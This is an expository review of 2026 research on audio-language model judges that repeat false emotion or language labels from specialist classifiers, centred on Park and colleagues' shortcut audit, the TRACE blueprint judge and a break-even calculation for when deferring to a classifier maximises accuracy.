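# When a model trusts a specialist signal over its own perception

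## The pattern and the terms needed to describe it

Many AI systems receive another system's output along with the raw data they have to judge. A model that rates voice recordings may get the audio and an emotion classifier's label, and a model that answers questions about a photograph may get the image and a list of objects from a detector. Some models copy this extra information for properties they cannot determine from the raw data and overrule it for properties they can. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) called this a capability-dependent shortcut in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*.

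In an invented example, an audio-language model (a language model that takes both sound and text as input) receives a recording of a man speaking French in an angry voice. The prompt also includes an incorrect label from an emotion classifier, "calm". When asked what emotion the man expresses, the model answers "calm". If the prompt instead contains the label "German" from a language classifier, and the question is which language the man speaks in the same recording, the model answers "French" despite the incorrect label.

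### Terms and measures

The target attribute is the property the model has to report. In the example, it is emotion for one question and language for the other. An auxiliary channel is any input besides the raw data that contains a claim about the target attribute, whether it is in the prompt, a metadata field or a reference answer. The claim is a specialist signal if it comes from a system built to predict only that attribute, as the classifier's "calm" does. A user's remark that the man sounds calm would be an auxiliary channel but not a specialist signal.

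Unaided accuracy is how often the model reports the attribute correctly from the raw data alone. It should be compared with chance. Random guessing among K equally common classes is right in 1/K of cases, which is 12.5% for eight emotions and 25% for four languages, so a score of 27% is well above chance on the emotions but barely above it on the languages. Unaided accuracy measures only the model's answers, and a model can hold information that it fails to report. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open audio-language models, and on every task they probed, the best classifier beat the model's own answers.

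A wrong-label test gives the model a deliberately false label and measures the follow rate, the share of trials in which the model repeats that label. Park and colleagues set the chance level of the follow rate at c = 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. This is how often a model would give the supplied label if it always missed the true answer and picked at random among the other classes. A model that guesses over all K classes would give it slightly less often, in 1/K of trials. To compare attributes with different numbers of classes, they rescale a follow rate F to (F − c)/(1 − c) and set negative values to zero. A raw rate of 0.60 then becomes 0.53 with eight classes and 0.40 with four.

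A model can be wrong without following the label, so its error rate can be higher than its follow rate. For example, it might answer "sad" when the voice is angry and the label is "calm".

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the usual data but fails when an easy cue stops matching the answer. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the answer in the data without bearing on it. A specialist signal such as a classifier's label doesn't quite fit the definition of a spurious cue, because it does bear on the answer and is often right. A model with poor unaided accuracy can even do better by copying the label, but copying does harm when the label is false.

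### What has to hold for the pattern to appear

The pattern has three conditions. The auxiliary channel contains a claim about the attribute in question, the model cannot determine that attribute well from the raw data, and the model adopts the claim without checking it.

An experiment in *Acoustic Cue Alignment in Audio Language Models for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller, 2026) is relevant to the requirement that the channel name the answer. The experimenters gave Audio Flamingo 3, an open audio-language model, clips from IEMOCAP, a corpus of acted English dialogues, and asked for one of four emotions. With the audio they supplied six written descriptors of properties such as energy, pitch and voice quality, none of which named an emotion. Correct descriptors raised average recall over the four emotions from 0.754 to 0.776. With reversed descriptors,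 which gave a very quiet voice "very high" energy, recall was 0.758, no worse than with audio alone. The false descriptors did not lower recall as a false label might, and this may be because they named no emotion. But Audio Flamingo 3 also recognises these four emotions fairly well from audio alone, which could explain the result too, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

The clause about checking is the hardest to establish. A high follow rate shows that the model's answers usually matched the label, but not what happened during arbitration, the step at which a model settles a conflict between two sources of evidence. The model may have given the audio some weight, but less than the label, or it may have ignored the audio.

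Several other failures produce similar behavior. Sycophancy is yielding to a user's opinion, as when a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. Position bias is a preference for the first or second of two options, and it can occur even when the input contains no claim about the attribute. Text dominance is following written claims over conflicting audio or images. Any of these may occur regardless of what the model can perceive. The capability-dependent shortcut is narrower because it implies that the follow rate falls as unaided accuracy rises. A model that repeats false labels about things it reports correctly on its own does not fit this pattern.

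Zhang and Hain (2026), in *From Speech to Editable Concepts*, describe a case close to text dominance that involves no specialist signal. They used CREMA-D, a corpus in which actors speak twelve neutral sentences in six emotions, and described each clip in words to Qwen2.5, an open text model from Alibaba. Given pitch, loudness and speaking rate, the model scored 27.88 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight. Adding the transcript cut the score to 5.87, because the model now called most clips neutral. The sentences' neutral wording caused this, without any statement that the speaker was neutral. After fine-tuning on the corpus, adding the transcript raised the score slightly, from 43.03 to 44.21. Strictly speaking, both inputs were text, since the model received only a description of the voice.

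### Why designers supply specialist signals

There are sensible reasons for this practice. *Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of them with TRACE, a system that compares two spoken replies from voice assistants to the same request. Developers commonly use either a language model that reads transcripts for this, which misses tone of voice, or an audio-language model, which costs more and whose reasons are hard to inspect. TRACE is designed to give a text model some access to the sound while keeping its reasoning ability and low price.

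It works in two stages and needs no training. First, a set of inexpensive tools analyses each of the two replies and writes the results into a structured text file, the "blueprint". A text model then reads the request and both blueprints and gives separate verdicts on content, voice quality and delivery (tone, emotion, pace and the like, which the paper calls paralinguistics). Each verdict is that the first reply is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are bad. A fixed rule combines these into an overall verdict, which anyone can trace back to the separate ones.

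The blueprint contains a transcript from the speech recogniser Whisper, similarity scores for sixteen accents, four estimates of audio quality, and measurements of pitch, loudness and speaking rate. It also contains scores from emotion2vec+, a classifier that scores nine emotion categories, including "other" and "unknown". Unlike the pitch figure, which is a plain measurement, the emotion scores are a specialist signal. They can indicate very high confidence. In the paper's sample blueprint, "neutral" has a score of 1.0 and every other category 0.0. The text model receives no audio, so it cannot check these scores against the sound.

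Chandra and colleagues relabelled two existing datasets of paired replies, SpeakBench and S2S-Arena, and measured how often each kind of judge matched the human verdict. The judges in the table below all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the same combining rules. The last row was calculated from the published label counts, without a model.

| Agreement with human labels (%) | SpeakBench, overall | SpeakBench, delivery | S2S-Arena, overall | S2S-Arena, delivery |
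|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio judge | 61.1 | 21.4 | 47.5 | 37.7 |
| Transcript-only judge | 62.7 | 29.8 | 45.9 | 35.4 |
| TRACE | 68.6 | 39.6 | 57.0 | 48.1 |
| Random guess | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Always "both bad" | 17.1 | 77.1 | 57.6 | 55.1 |

TRACE leads the other judges in every column. Its overall result on SpeakBench is more reliable than the one on S2S-Arena, though its lead over the transcript-only judge shrinks to 1.5 points (62.1 against 60.6) when OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces Gemini. On S2S-Arena, the human labels call both replies bad in 181 of 314 pairs, so always giving that verdict would score slightly higher than TRACE. Much of TRACE's score there also comes from the combining rule, which calls a pair bad overall whenever its content or its delivery is bad. With a simple majority vote instead, TRACE falls to 40.4% and the audio judge to 37.1%. On delivery, the dimension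 the blueprint was designed for, every judge does worse on both datasets than always giving the same answer would. Two student annotators produced the human labels, each labeling one dataset.

The claim that TRACE saves money is easier to accept. Running SpeakBench with GPT-4o cost $12.53 for the audio judge, $2.76 for the transcript-only judge and $4.16 for TRACE. Audio input accounted for $10.95 of the audio judge's cost, while the extra tools in TRACE added only cents.

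Chandra and colleagues also removed parts of the blueprint one at a time. Without the emotion scores, overall agreement on S2S-Arena dropped from 57.0% to 42.4%, and removing any other part caused no drop. On SpeakBench, removing the emotion scores raised overall agreement slightly to 70.0%, a change within the noise they report, but it also raised agreement on delivery from 39.6% to 46.2%, which exceeds that noise. This one specialist signal thus accounted for much of the result on S2S-Arena and apparently made the result worse on SpeakBench. The scores do not show whether the text model combined the emotion reading with the pitch and loudness figures or simply adopted it, and that doubt led Park and colleagues to their audit.

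A designer could avoid the doubt by leaving out the emotion label and supplying only descriptions, but performance can drop sharply. Zhang and Hain fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model, on CREMA-D and got a macro-F1 of 45.57 from written descriptions and 78.67 from the recordings. On IEMOCAP, where the words carry more of the emotion, the difference was under 8 points. When the emotion is mainly in the voice, a few adjectives about pitch and volume leave much of it out, and adding an emotion label looks like an easy way to restore it.

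### Whether specialists are still better at emotion

All of this assumes that the specialist is more accurate than the general model that uses its signal. For emotion in speech, research from 2026 only partly supports that assumption.

Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Audio System One Model*, ran the most direct comparison, on 3,113 podcast clips with eight emotion classes. They tested six general audio-language models without task-specific training, and the best, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, reached a macro-F1 of 0.311 (here on a scale from 0 to 1). Of three classifiers that the team trained on the same corpus, one scored 0.259, another 0.333, a margin over Qwen that could be noise, and the third, which also uses a transcript, 0.400. Emotion2vec+, the classifier inside TRACE, scored only 0.235 without further training, below four of the six general models. On 21 other corpora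 it scored 0.667, against 0.313 for the best general model, but its developers had fine-tuned it on a collection that includes 17 of those corpora. A specialist's advantage appears to depend on how closely its training data resemble the recordings at hand, and someone who adds its output to a prompt may not know how close that match is.

General models also catch up once they get the same training. An audio-language model that Bellver-Soler and colleagues fine-tuned on the podcast corpus reached 0.357, ahead of the audio-only classifiers. *SpeechSense* (2026), a dataset of finely graded attitudes in speech, shows this more clearly. Every kind of model scored near random without training, but after training, audio-language models reached 53–57% macro-F1, compared with 42–45% for dedicated speech encoders. In *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026),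 a model that matches audio to text beat a supervised classifier even without this training, scoring 0.742 to the classifier's 0.695 on RAVDESS, a corpus of acted emotion. But 0.742 is the best result from many prompt settings, and the results varied a good deal between them.

The six general models in the podcast comparison were all open and each had fewer than ten billion parameters. Larger closed models may need less help. Peng and colleagues tested models on tasks about the recording as a whole, such as identifying who is speaking and with what emotion. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.3%, while 19 open models averaged 46.7%.

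Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) also tested closed models in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*. They work at Hume AI, which has its own voice products. The clearest specialist lead was in speaker identity, where a dedicated model correctly judged whether two clips came from the same person in 89.5% of cases, compared with 69.0% for the best general model. They ran no dedicated emotion classifier, so the benchmark doesn't settle whether a specialist would also lead there. Unaided accuracy on emotion depended heavily on the form of the question. The best system picked the right emotion out of 48 in only 22.7% of clips, but the best reached 88.5% when the task was to say which of two clips expressed a given emotion more strongly.

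## The speech-judging experiment that named the pattern

Developers who use an audio-language model to rate speech usually check it by comparing its ratings with human ones. Park and colleagues doubted that this check is enough, because a model can agree with people without using the recording if the prompt already contains something that points to the answer. They audited three common set-ups where this could happen: a written "blueprint" of a clip's features (the format TRACE uses), a prompt that includes a reference answer, and a comparison of two clips. They use the capability-dependent shortcut to explain the results of the blueprint test.

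### The judges, the recordings and the specialists

Two of the six judges are closed models, Google's Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-Audio. The other four have open weights: Nvidia's Audio-Flamingo-3, Mistral's Voxtral-Small-24B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. The Instruct version of Qwen3-Omni answers directly, and the Thinking version reasons in writing first.

For emotion, Park and colleagues took 240 clips from RAVDESS, the acted corpus. Twenty-four professional actors recorded it in a studio, as Livingstone and Russo (2018) describe in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*. Each actor spoke two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in eight emotions: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted and surprised. Both sentences occur with every emotion, so the emotion can't be inferred from a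 transcript.

People also find these emotions hard to identify. Livingstone and Russo had 247 students rate the corpus, with ten ratings for each clip. The students picked the intended emotion in 62% of voice-only ratings of spoken clips. They were right 91% of the time for strong anger and 29% of the time for happiness at normal intensity. A judge that scores 0.5 on these clips is closer to human performance than to the 0.125 it would get by guessing.

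For language, the audit used clips in four languages from FLEURS, a multilingual corpus of people reading sentences aloud. An important difference from the other set of clips is that a transcript reveals the answer here, since anyone who can recognise written French can tell that a sentence is in French.

The emotion labels came from emotion2vec+, the classifier inside TRACE, which was right on 80% of the clips. The language specialist was right on all of them. The 80% may overstate how well the classifier handles new speech, because its training data may have included some of the audit's clips. According to the model card for *emotion2vec+*, its developers fine-tuned the smallest version on data from *EmoBox* (2024), a benchmark that gathers many emotion corpora, including RAVDESS. They built each larger version on data derived from the one before.

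The classifier's errors are probably not spread evenly over the emotions, because none of its nine output categories is "calm". If the 240 clips were divided equally among the eight emotions, 30 would be calm. An accuracy of 80% means 48 errors, so calm clips could account for more than half of the errors, unless the experimenters counted "neutral" as correct for those clips.

### What the blueprint test varied

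In the blueprint test, the judge had to report the emotion or the language of a clip from a structured text file about it, with or without the recording. Park and colleagues ran seven versions of the test. The main ones were these:

- Audio only. This gives the unaided accuracy.
- A skeleton, which has the layout of the blueprint but no signal about the target attribute.
- A "true" specialist label, without audio.
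- A false specialist label, without audio.
- A false specialist label together with the audio.
- "No frame", which has a false label and no audio, and drops the framing around the label.

With the skeleton, every judge scored at the base rate on both attributes. Adding the "true" label raised every judge to the specialist's accuracy, whether or not that judge could identify the attribute from sound. Neither result is surprising, because a judge with no recording has little information besides the label.

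The name "true" is misleading, though, because the label was almost certainly the classifier's actual output, including its mistakes. The audit describes it as the correct label, but a judge that always copied a correct label would score 1.00, and on emotion the judges scored 0.80, the same as the classifier. The judges repeated the classifier's mistakes, so this amounts to a small wrong-label test with naturally occurring errors, although the judges had no way to notice them.

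The "no frame" results are more puzzling. Several judges scored above 0.5 on emotion, although they had no recording, the spoken sentence was uninformative, and the only emotion label in the prompt was false. The blueprint's acoustic figures could have helped a little, but probably not that much. Gemini-3-Flash reached only 0.47 with the recording, and when Zhang and Hain gave a text model descriptions of pitch, loudness and speaking rate, it scored under 28 out of 100 on six emotions. Something in the inputs or the scoring must differ from the description. Until a revised version explains the difference, these scores are not evidence about whether authoritative wording makes a judge copy a label.

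### Emotion: most judges repeat the false label

The most informative version gives the judge both the false label and the audio, because it could use the audio to notice the error. The table shows accuracy, so a judge that always copied the false label would score 0.

| Judge | Emotion, false label with audio | Language, audio only | Language, false label with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.10 | 0.99–1.00 | near 1.00 |
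| GPT-Audio | 0.10 or below | 0.99–1.00 | near 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.10 or below | 0.99–1.00 | near 1.00 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.38 | 0.99 | near 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.10 or below | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.10 or below | 0.03 | 0.72 |

Five of the six judges scored no higher than 0.10 on emotion, even though they had the recording. But four of the six overruled the false language label almost every time. Park and colleagues conclude that the blueprint creates a shortcut only for attributes that a given judge cannot infer from audio.

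Chance doesn't explain the contrast. Across repeated runs with some randomness in the judges' answers, no score varied by more than 0.038. With 240 clips, the margin of error on a score near 0.5 is about six percentage points, and the differences are many times larger.

This explanation fits Gemini-3-Flash less well. It scored 0.47 on emotion from the audio alone, nearly four times chance and three quarters of the students' score on the whole corpus. With the false label added, its score fell to 0.10.

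If Gemini recognises the emotion in a share k of the clips and guesses evenly among the eight labels in the rest, its unaided accuracy is k + (1 − k)/8. Setting this equal to 0.47 gives k ≈ 0.39. If Gemini copied the false label only for clips whose emotion it could not recognise, it would still answer about 39% of them all correctly, but it answered only 10% correctly. On these assumptions, it copied the label on roughly three quarters of the clips it could judge correctly by itself.

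So the rule fails for Gemini if it applies to single clips, but it might still hold for an attribute as a whole. A judge could treat emotion in general as something it is bad at and always defer to the specialist, which would usually be the better choice if the specialist is right 80% of the time and the judge 47%. But "cannot infer from audio" would then be too strong, because the judge recognises the emotion in nearly two out of five clips.

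The meaning of the 0.47 is also somewhat uncertain, because unaided accuracy depends on the prompt. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested Audio-Flamingo-3 and Qwen2-Audio, an older Alibaba model, on 35 emotion corpora with five prompts each. Qwen2-Audio's best and worst prompts differed by more than 20 points of macro-F1 on 11 corpora. On CREMA-D, whose sentences reveal as little about emotion as those in RAVDESS, asking the models to transcribe the words before naming the emotion cut Qwen2-Audio's score from 66.2 to 19.5 and Audio-Flamingo-3's from 59.8 to 39.6.

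Those prompts asked the model to write a transcript, whereas the blueprint supplies one, so the effect may not carry over. Still, a long text file about a clip might make a judge worse at using the sound, even if the file contains no false label. If so, part of the drop in performance from audio only to audio plus a mislabelled blueprint would be due to the rest of the text rather than the label. This can't explain most of Gemini's drop, because Gemini repeated the false specialist label in 86% of trials in a later part of the audit.

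In the pairwise test, judges compared two clips and then the same clips in reverse order. Some judges showed a strong position bias. When the two clips were joined into one recording, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position in every trial of all four tasks. On the emotion pairs, however, Audio-Flamingo-3 chose the correct clip in 95% of trials, Gemini-3-Flash in 92% and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct in 87%. Always choosing the same position would give 50%.

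Gemini and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct can thus extract a good deal about emotion from sound when asked to make comparisons, but both accepted a false label when they had to name the emotion of one clip. The two results are compatible because naming one of eight emotions is harder. A judge's measured capability on an attribute therefore depends on the task, and the explanation depends on which measure one uses.

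### Language: the judges may have read the answer

The argument rests mainly on the language results, because they show judges overruling a specialist. Park and colleagues say the judges ignored the false label because they could hear which language was being spoken. But the blueprint also contains a transcript, and five of the six judges still scored 0.96 to 1.00 on language when given the blueprint without the audio.

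A judge that sees the label "German" next to a French sentence can reject the label by reading the sentence, without using the recording. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the four successful judges checked the label against the sound or against the words. The emotion test uses the same format, but reading couldn't expose a wrong label there because the two RAVDESS sentences fit every emotion equally well.

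The scores of the two weaker judges suggest that they used the written route. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking identified the language in 36% of clips from audio alone and in 64% when it also had the blueprint with the false label. Voxtral went from 3% to 72%. A false language label cannot make a judge better at identifying the language, so the improvement must have come from something else in the prompt, probably the transcript.

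Park and colleagues use these same two judges as support. They say Voxtral ends up furthest below the ceiling because it cannot infer language from audio, while Qwen3-Omni-Thinking can do so partially and ends up in between. Their own figures show the opposite order. Voxtral scored 0.72 against the false label despite its lower unaided accuracy, and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking scored 0.64. Both scored below the four strong judges, as the rule predicts, but Voxtral followed the label less than Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, or at least made fewer errors.

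Voxtral's unaided score of 3% is too far below the 25% expected from guessing for ignorance to explain it. Either Voxtral systematically gave wrong answers, or it often gave no usable answer, for instance by transcribing the clip instead of naming its language.

The reference test supports the second possibility. Park and colleagues reported that their software could interpret only 10% of Voxtral's answers about language in that test, but 100% of its answers about emotion, so the problem was specific to the language question. If the same thing happened in the audio-only test, the 0.03 result measures how well Voxtral followed instructions about the form of the answer. The blueprint's fixed fields may have helped it answer in the required form, which would be another reason for the jump to 0.72, unrelated to hearing or copying.

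Without Voxtral, the evidence that copying varies with ability on language comes down to one judge, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking.

### A reference answer in four places

The second set-up replaces the classifier's label inside a blueprint with a sentence that states a false reference answer. The judge gets this sentence along with the audio. Park and colleagues tried four placements: two positions in the prompt labelled "before" and "after", the system instruction (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request), and a hint in the scoring rubric.

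The measure here is the follow rate. Chance is 1/7 for the eight emotions and 1/3 for the four languages. GPT-Audio, for example, followed the "after" reference on emotion in 45% of trials, which becomes 0.36 after rescaling for chance. The table gives the raw rates.

| Judge | Emotion, before | Emotion, after | Emotion, system | Emotion, rubric | Language, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
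| GPT-Audio | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Placement made a large difference. GPT-Audio repeated the false emotion in 45% of trials with the "after" reference and in 99% when the reference was in the rubric, although it recognised emotion equally well in both cases. Park and colleagues suggest that the reference is more persuasive when it appears somewhere with more authority. This fits the emotion results for four judges, which followed the reference most when it was in the rubric or the system instruction. It doesn't fit Audio-Flamingo-3 and Voxtral, which followed the "after" reference most.

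Audio-Flamingo-3 is the clearest exception to the capability-dependent rule in the audit. With only the audio, it names the language correctly in 99% of clips. It still repeated the false language in 89% of trials when the rubric contained a false reference, in 60% when the reference was in the "after" position, and in 34% when it was in the system instruction. On emotion, where the judge was weaker, its copying rate never exceeded 41%. The rule predicts the reverse, that a judge will copy more on tasks it does less well. Park and colleagues claim the capability-dependent shortcut only for the blueprint test, which uses a different protocol from the reference test, but a general rule about how models treat claims in a prompt would have to account for this case.

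Park and colleagues report that every other judge stayed at chance on language. Their rescaling obscures GPT-Audio's result, because the chance level of 1/3 assumes a judge that always misses the true language, and GPT-Audio hardly ever misses it. If a judge has unaided accuracy a and its errors fall evenly on the other K − 1 labels, it will give any particular false label in (1 − a)/(K − 1) of trials without outside influence. For a = 0.99 and K = 4, that is about 0.3%.

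GPT-Audio gave the false language in 27% of trials with the rubric reference and in 10% to 12% with the other placements. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct gave it in 18% of the rubric trials. Both judges identify language almost perfectly without help, so the reference seems to have caused nearly all of these answers. The rescaled rate is zero for both, because 0.27 and 0.18 are below 1/3. Of the four judges that identify language almost perfectly without help, only Gemini-3-Flash ignored the false reference in every placement.

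Qwen3-Omni-Thinking deviates in the other direction. It identified the language from the audio in only 36% of clips, so the rule predicts frequent copying. But its follow rates on language were 0.15, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.33, none above chance. Voxtral's low rates in the last column mean little because so few of its answers were usable.

### Both cues in conflict with the audio

Park and colleagues then compared the two channels directly on RAVDESS. Each clip appeared with no cue, with a false reference, with a false specialist label, and with both. Each figure is the share of trials in which the judge gave the false emotion.

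| Judge | No cue | False reference | False specialist label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.23 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Every judge gave the false emotion more often with the specialist label than with the reference. The rates were 91% and 30% for Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, and 86% and 41% for Voxtral. Adding the reference to the specialist label changed little for five of the judges. A judge's ability to recognise emotion is the same in both conditions, so how often it copies must also depend on the channel. The specialist label comes as a field in a structured file and the reference comes as a sentence, so the label's stronger effect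 could be due to its apparent source or just its format.

If the experimenters had drawn each false emotion at random from the seven wrong ones, a judge with no cue would choose it in at most 1/7 of trials (14%), even if it never gave the right answer. In the column without a cue, five of the six judges exceed this, and Gemini reaches 44%. So the false emotions must have been ones the judges tended to give anyway, such as the most easily confused ones.

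The false labels were therefore often plausible, which makes them easier for a judge to accept than absurd ones. The raw figures also overstate the specialist label's effect, which is better measured as the increase over the first column. The label still had a very large effect, raising the rate by 42 points for Gemini, 54 for Voxtral, 64 for Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, 77 for GPT-Audio and 78 for Qwen3-Omni-Thinking.

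Audio-Flamingo-3 chose the false emotion less often when the prompt named it. It chose that emotion in 70% of trials without any cue, 52% with the specialist label and 16% with the reference. The 52% therefore isn't evidence that it followed the specialist. The drop most likely happened because the model's default answer changes whenever the prompt changes, much as its scores did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

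The same row bears on whether capability explains the copying. Audio-Flamingo-3 gave the false emotion in 70% of trials, so it can have been right in at most 30%. If the clips in this comparison are typical, it is worse than Gemini at naming emotions from audio, yet the false label affected it least of all the judges. Audio-Flamingo-3 did well on emotion in the pairwise test, so it may recognize emotion better than its single-clip answers suggest, but Gemini did almost as well on that test and copied the false label far more.

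### What six judges and two attributes can establish

The audit shows that a false specialist label can dominate an audio-language model's answers even when the model has the recording. It found this in five judges from four developers, on an attribute that specialist classifiers routinely supply. The effect is too large and too stable to be noise. The audit also shows that the same judges don't repeat every label they get in this format, since four of them almost always rejected the false language label. For anyone who runs a judge like TRACE with audio added, the results are a serious warning about the emotion field.

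The experiment is much weaker evidence that unaided accuracy determines whether a judge copies the specialist signal or overrules it. Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and attribute fit that explanation, with five judges copying on emotion and four overruling on language, but they amount to a single contrast between emotion and language, repeated across similar models. Any other difference between the two attributes could produce it.

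The language and emotion tasks differ in several ways. The transcript settles the language question but is useless for the emotion question. There are also eight emotions and only four languages. Emotions overlap, and people who listen to these clips often disagree about them, whereas the languages are distinct. A judge may therefore treat a false emotion label as a reasonable second opinion and a false language label as an obvious mistake, even if it is equally good at both tasks.

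Comparisons within one attribute would avoid these problems, but the audit has few of them. On language, four judges score at the ceiling, one has an unaided score that may reflect unusable answers, and only Qwen3-Omni-Thinking is an intermediate case. On emotion, Gemini's score of 0.47 did not visibly protect it. A more direct test would keep the language task, leave out the transcript, and add noise to the recordings in steps. If the rule is right, the follow rate should rise as the judges lose the ability to identify the language.

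Testing more attributes could also help distinguish judges that use the audio from those that rely on the transcript. Ayllon and colleagues found that many otherwise strong audio judges are weak at detecting synthetic speech, and that this skill is separate from recognising emotion. A transcript gives little evidence of whether a voice is synthetic, so a judge would have to check a false label for that attribute against the sound. The same is true of a false label about who is speaking.

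### Later tests on other models

The most similar later studies don't repeat the wrong-label test, but they include newer models and some of the same judges. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), who had all worked on TRACE, built 189 pairs of spoken requests for *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* Each pair had the same words but different emotions, such as anger and sadness. They wrote a suitable reply for each emotion and asked judges to choose between the replies.

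When Gemini-3-Flash heard one version of the request, it chose the suitable reply 52.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Instructing it to attend to the speaker's emotion raised this to 58.7%. When it heard both versions and had to match them with the two replies, it was right 79.4% of the time without the instruction and 83.1% with it. Voxtral-Small-24B scored between 52.9% and 54.0% in all four conditions.

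No prompt in these comparisons contained a false label, so the results can't show whether Gemini copies labels. But they bear on the explanation that Gemini copies emotion labels because it can't infer emotion from audio. Here, as in the pairwise test by Park and colleagues, Gemini distinguished emotions fairly well when it could compare two recordings, and poorly when it had only one. An emotion label in a prompt therefore helps when Gemini has only one recording, which is when it uses the sound least. The requests were mostly synthetic speech, but Miller and colleagues found a very similar pattern of successes and failures with human recordings.

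*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice systems in September 2026, including newer ones such as Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each system had to choose the right action for a caller whose voice or background contradicted the routine reading of the words, such as a customer who agrees to have the power cut off while a medical monitor beeps nearby. In one experiment, a text-only model given a correct written description of how the caller sounded chose correctly on 76% of emotional calls for which the prompt stated no rule. No audio system without such help got above 57%.

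A correct description of the voice thus still helps current systems a great deal, and developers have good reason to keep supplying one. Mangla's descriptions came from each call's specification, so they were more accurate than any real classifier's output would be. The experiment included no false descriptions, and it is still unknown whether Gemini 3.7 Flash would reject one based on what it heard.

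## How a model weighs a specialist's label against its own perception

A judge that recognises emotion poorly may have good reason to copy a label from a better classifier. The strength of that reason depends mainly on how often each source is right, and a short calculation gives the break-even point.

### The rule that maximises accuracy

Suppose an attribute has K equally common classes. The specialist is right with probability q, and the model's own perception is right with probability a, its unaided accuracy. Their errors are independent and fall evenly across the K − 1 wrong classes. The objective is for the model's final answer to be right as often as possible.

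When the two sources agree, the model has nothing to decide. When they conflict, one of three things has happened:

- The specialist is right and the model's perception is wrong, with probability q(1 − a).
- The perception is right and the specialist is wrong, with probability a(1 − q).
- Both are wrong and name different classes, with probability (1 − q)(1 − a)(K − 2)/(K − 1).

The specialist's label is more likely to be correct than the model's own when q(1 − a) > a(1 − q), which simplifies to q > a. Choosing a class that neither source named is never better, provided the more accurate source beats chance.

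Dividing each probability by the sum of the three gives the chances once a conflict has occurred. In the emotion test by Park and colleagues, K was 8 and the classifier's accuracy was 0.80. The table uses the unaided accuracies of Gemini-3-Flash (0.47) and Audio-Flamingo-3 (0.68).

| Unaided accuracy | Share of clips in conflict | Specialist right | Model's perception right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
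| 0.47 | 61% | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.68 | 45% | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In both cases the model should side with the specialist in every conflict. It would then always give the specialist's label, whatever it perceived itself, and be right 80% of the time. The follow rate should be 1 if the model's unaided accuracy is below 80% and 0 if it is above.

All six judges in the audit scored below 0.80 on emotion, so all six should have copied the specialist's label. Five came close to doing so. Audio-Flamingo-3, the most accurate of the six on single clips, only partly followed the false label.

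The no-cue column in the audit's comparison of the two channels most likely contains accuracy, although it is nominally the share of trials in which a judge gave the false emotion. Audio-Flamingo-3 has a value of 0.70 in that column, and it cannot have been right on 68% of clips and given one particular false answer on 70%. For five of the six judges, the no-cue value is also within 0.06 of their unaided accuracy. If the column does contain accuracy, it is not a baseline for copying, and the 0.70 does not contradict that ranking. It also gives no reason to think the judges already favoured the false labels, which Park and colleagues assigned by a fixed permutation of the classes.

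The language results are harder to reconcile with the rule. The language specialist was right on every clip, so no judge could be more accurate, and under the rule no judge had a reason to overrule it. Yet four judges rejected almost every false language label, so they do not compare their average accuracy with the specialist's true accuracy.

### Correlated errors, unknown accuracy and uneven confidence

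On average, the same source is better to trust whether or not the two sources' errors are independent. Let r be the probability that both are right. The specialist alone is right with probability q − r, and the model's perception alone with probability a − r. The difference is q − a, which doesn't depend on r.

Correlation between the model's and the specialist's errors does change how reliable their agreement is. With q = 0.80, a = 0.47 and independent errors, a label they agree on is right 96% of the time. If the model instead repeats every one of the specialist's mistakes, that falls to 70%, which is below the specialist's overall accuracy of 80%.

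When a classifier makes more errors on some labels than on others, the better source to trust can change for particular pairs of labels. The emotion classifier in the audit has no "calm" category, so it may well output "neutral" for a calm voice. If it outputs "neutral" and the model hears "calm", the classifier's label does little to distinguish the two, and the model should probably trust its own perception, even though the classifier is far more accurate overall.

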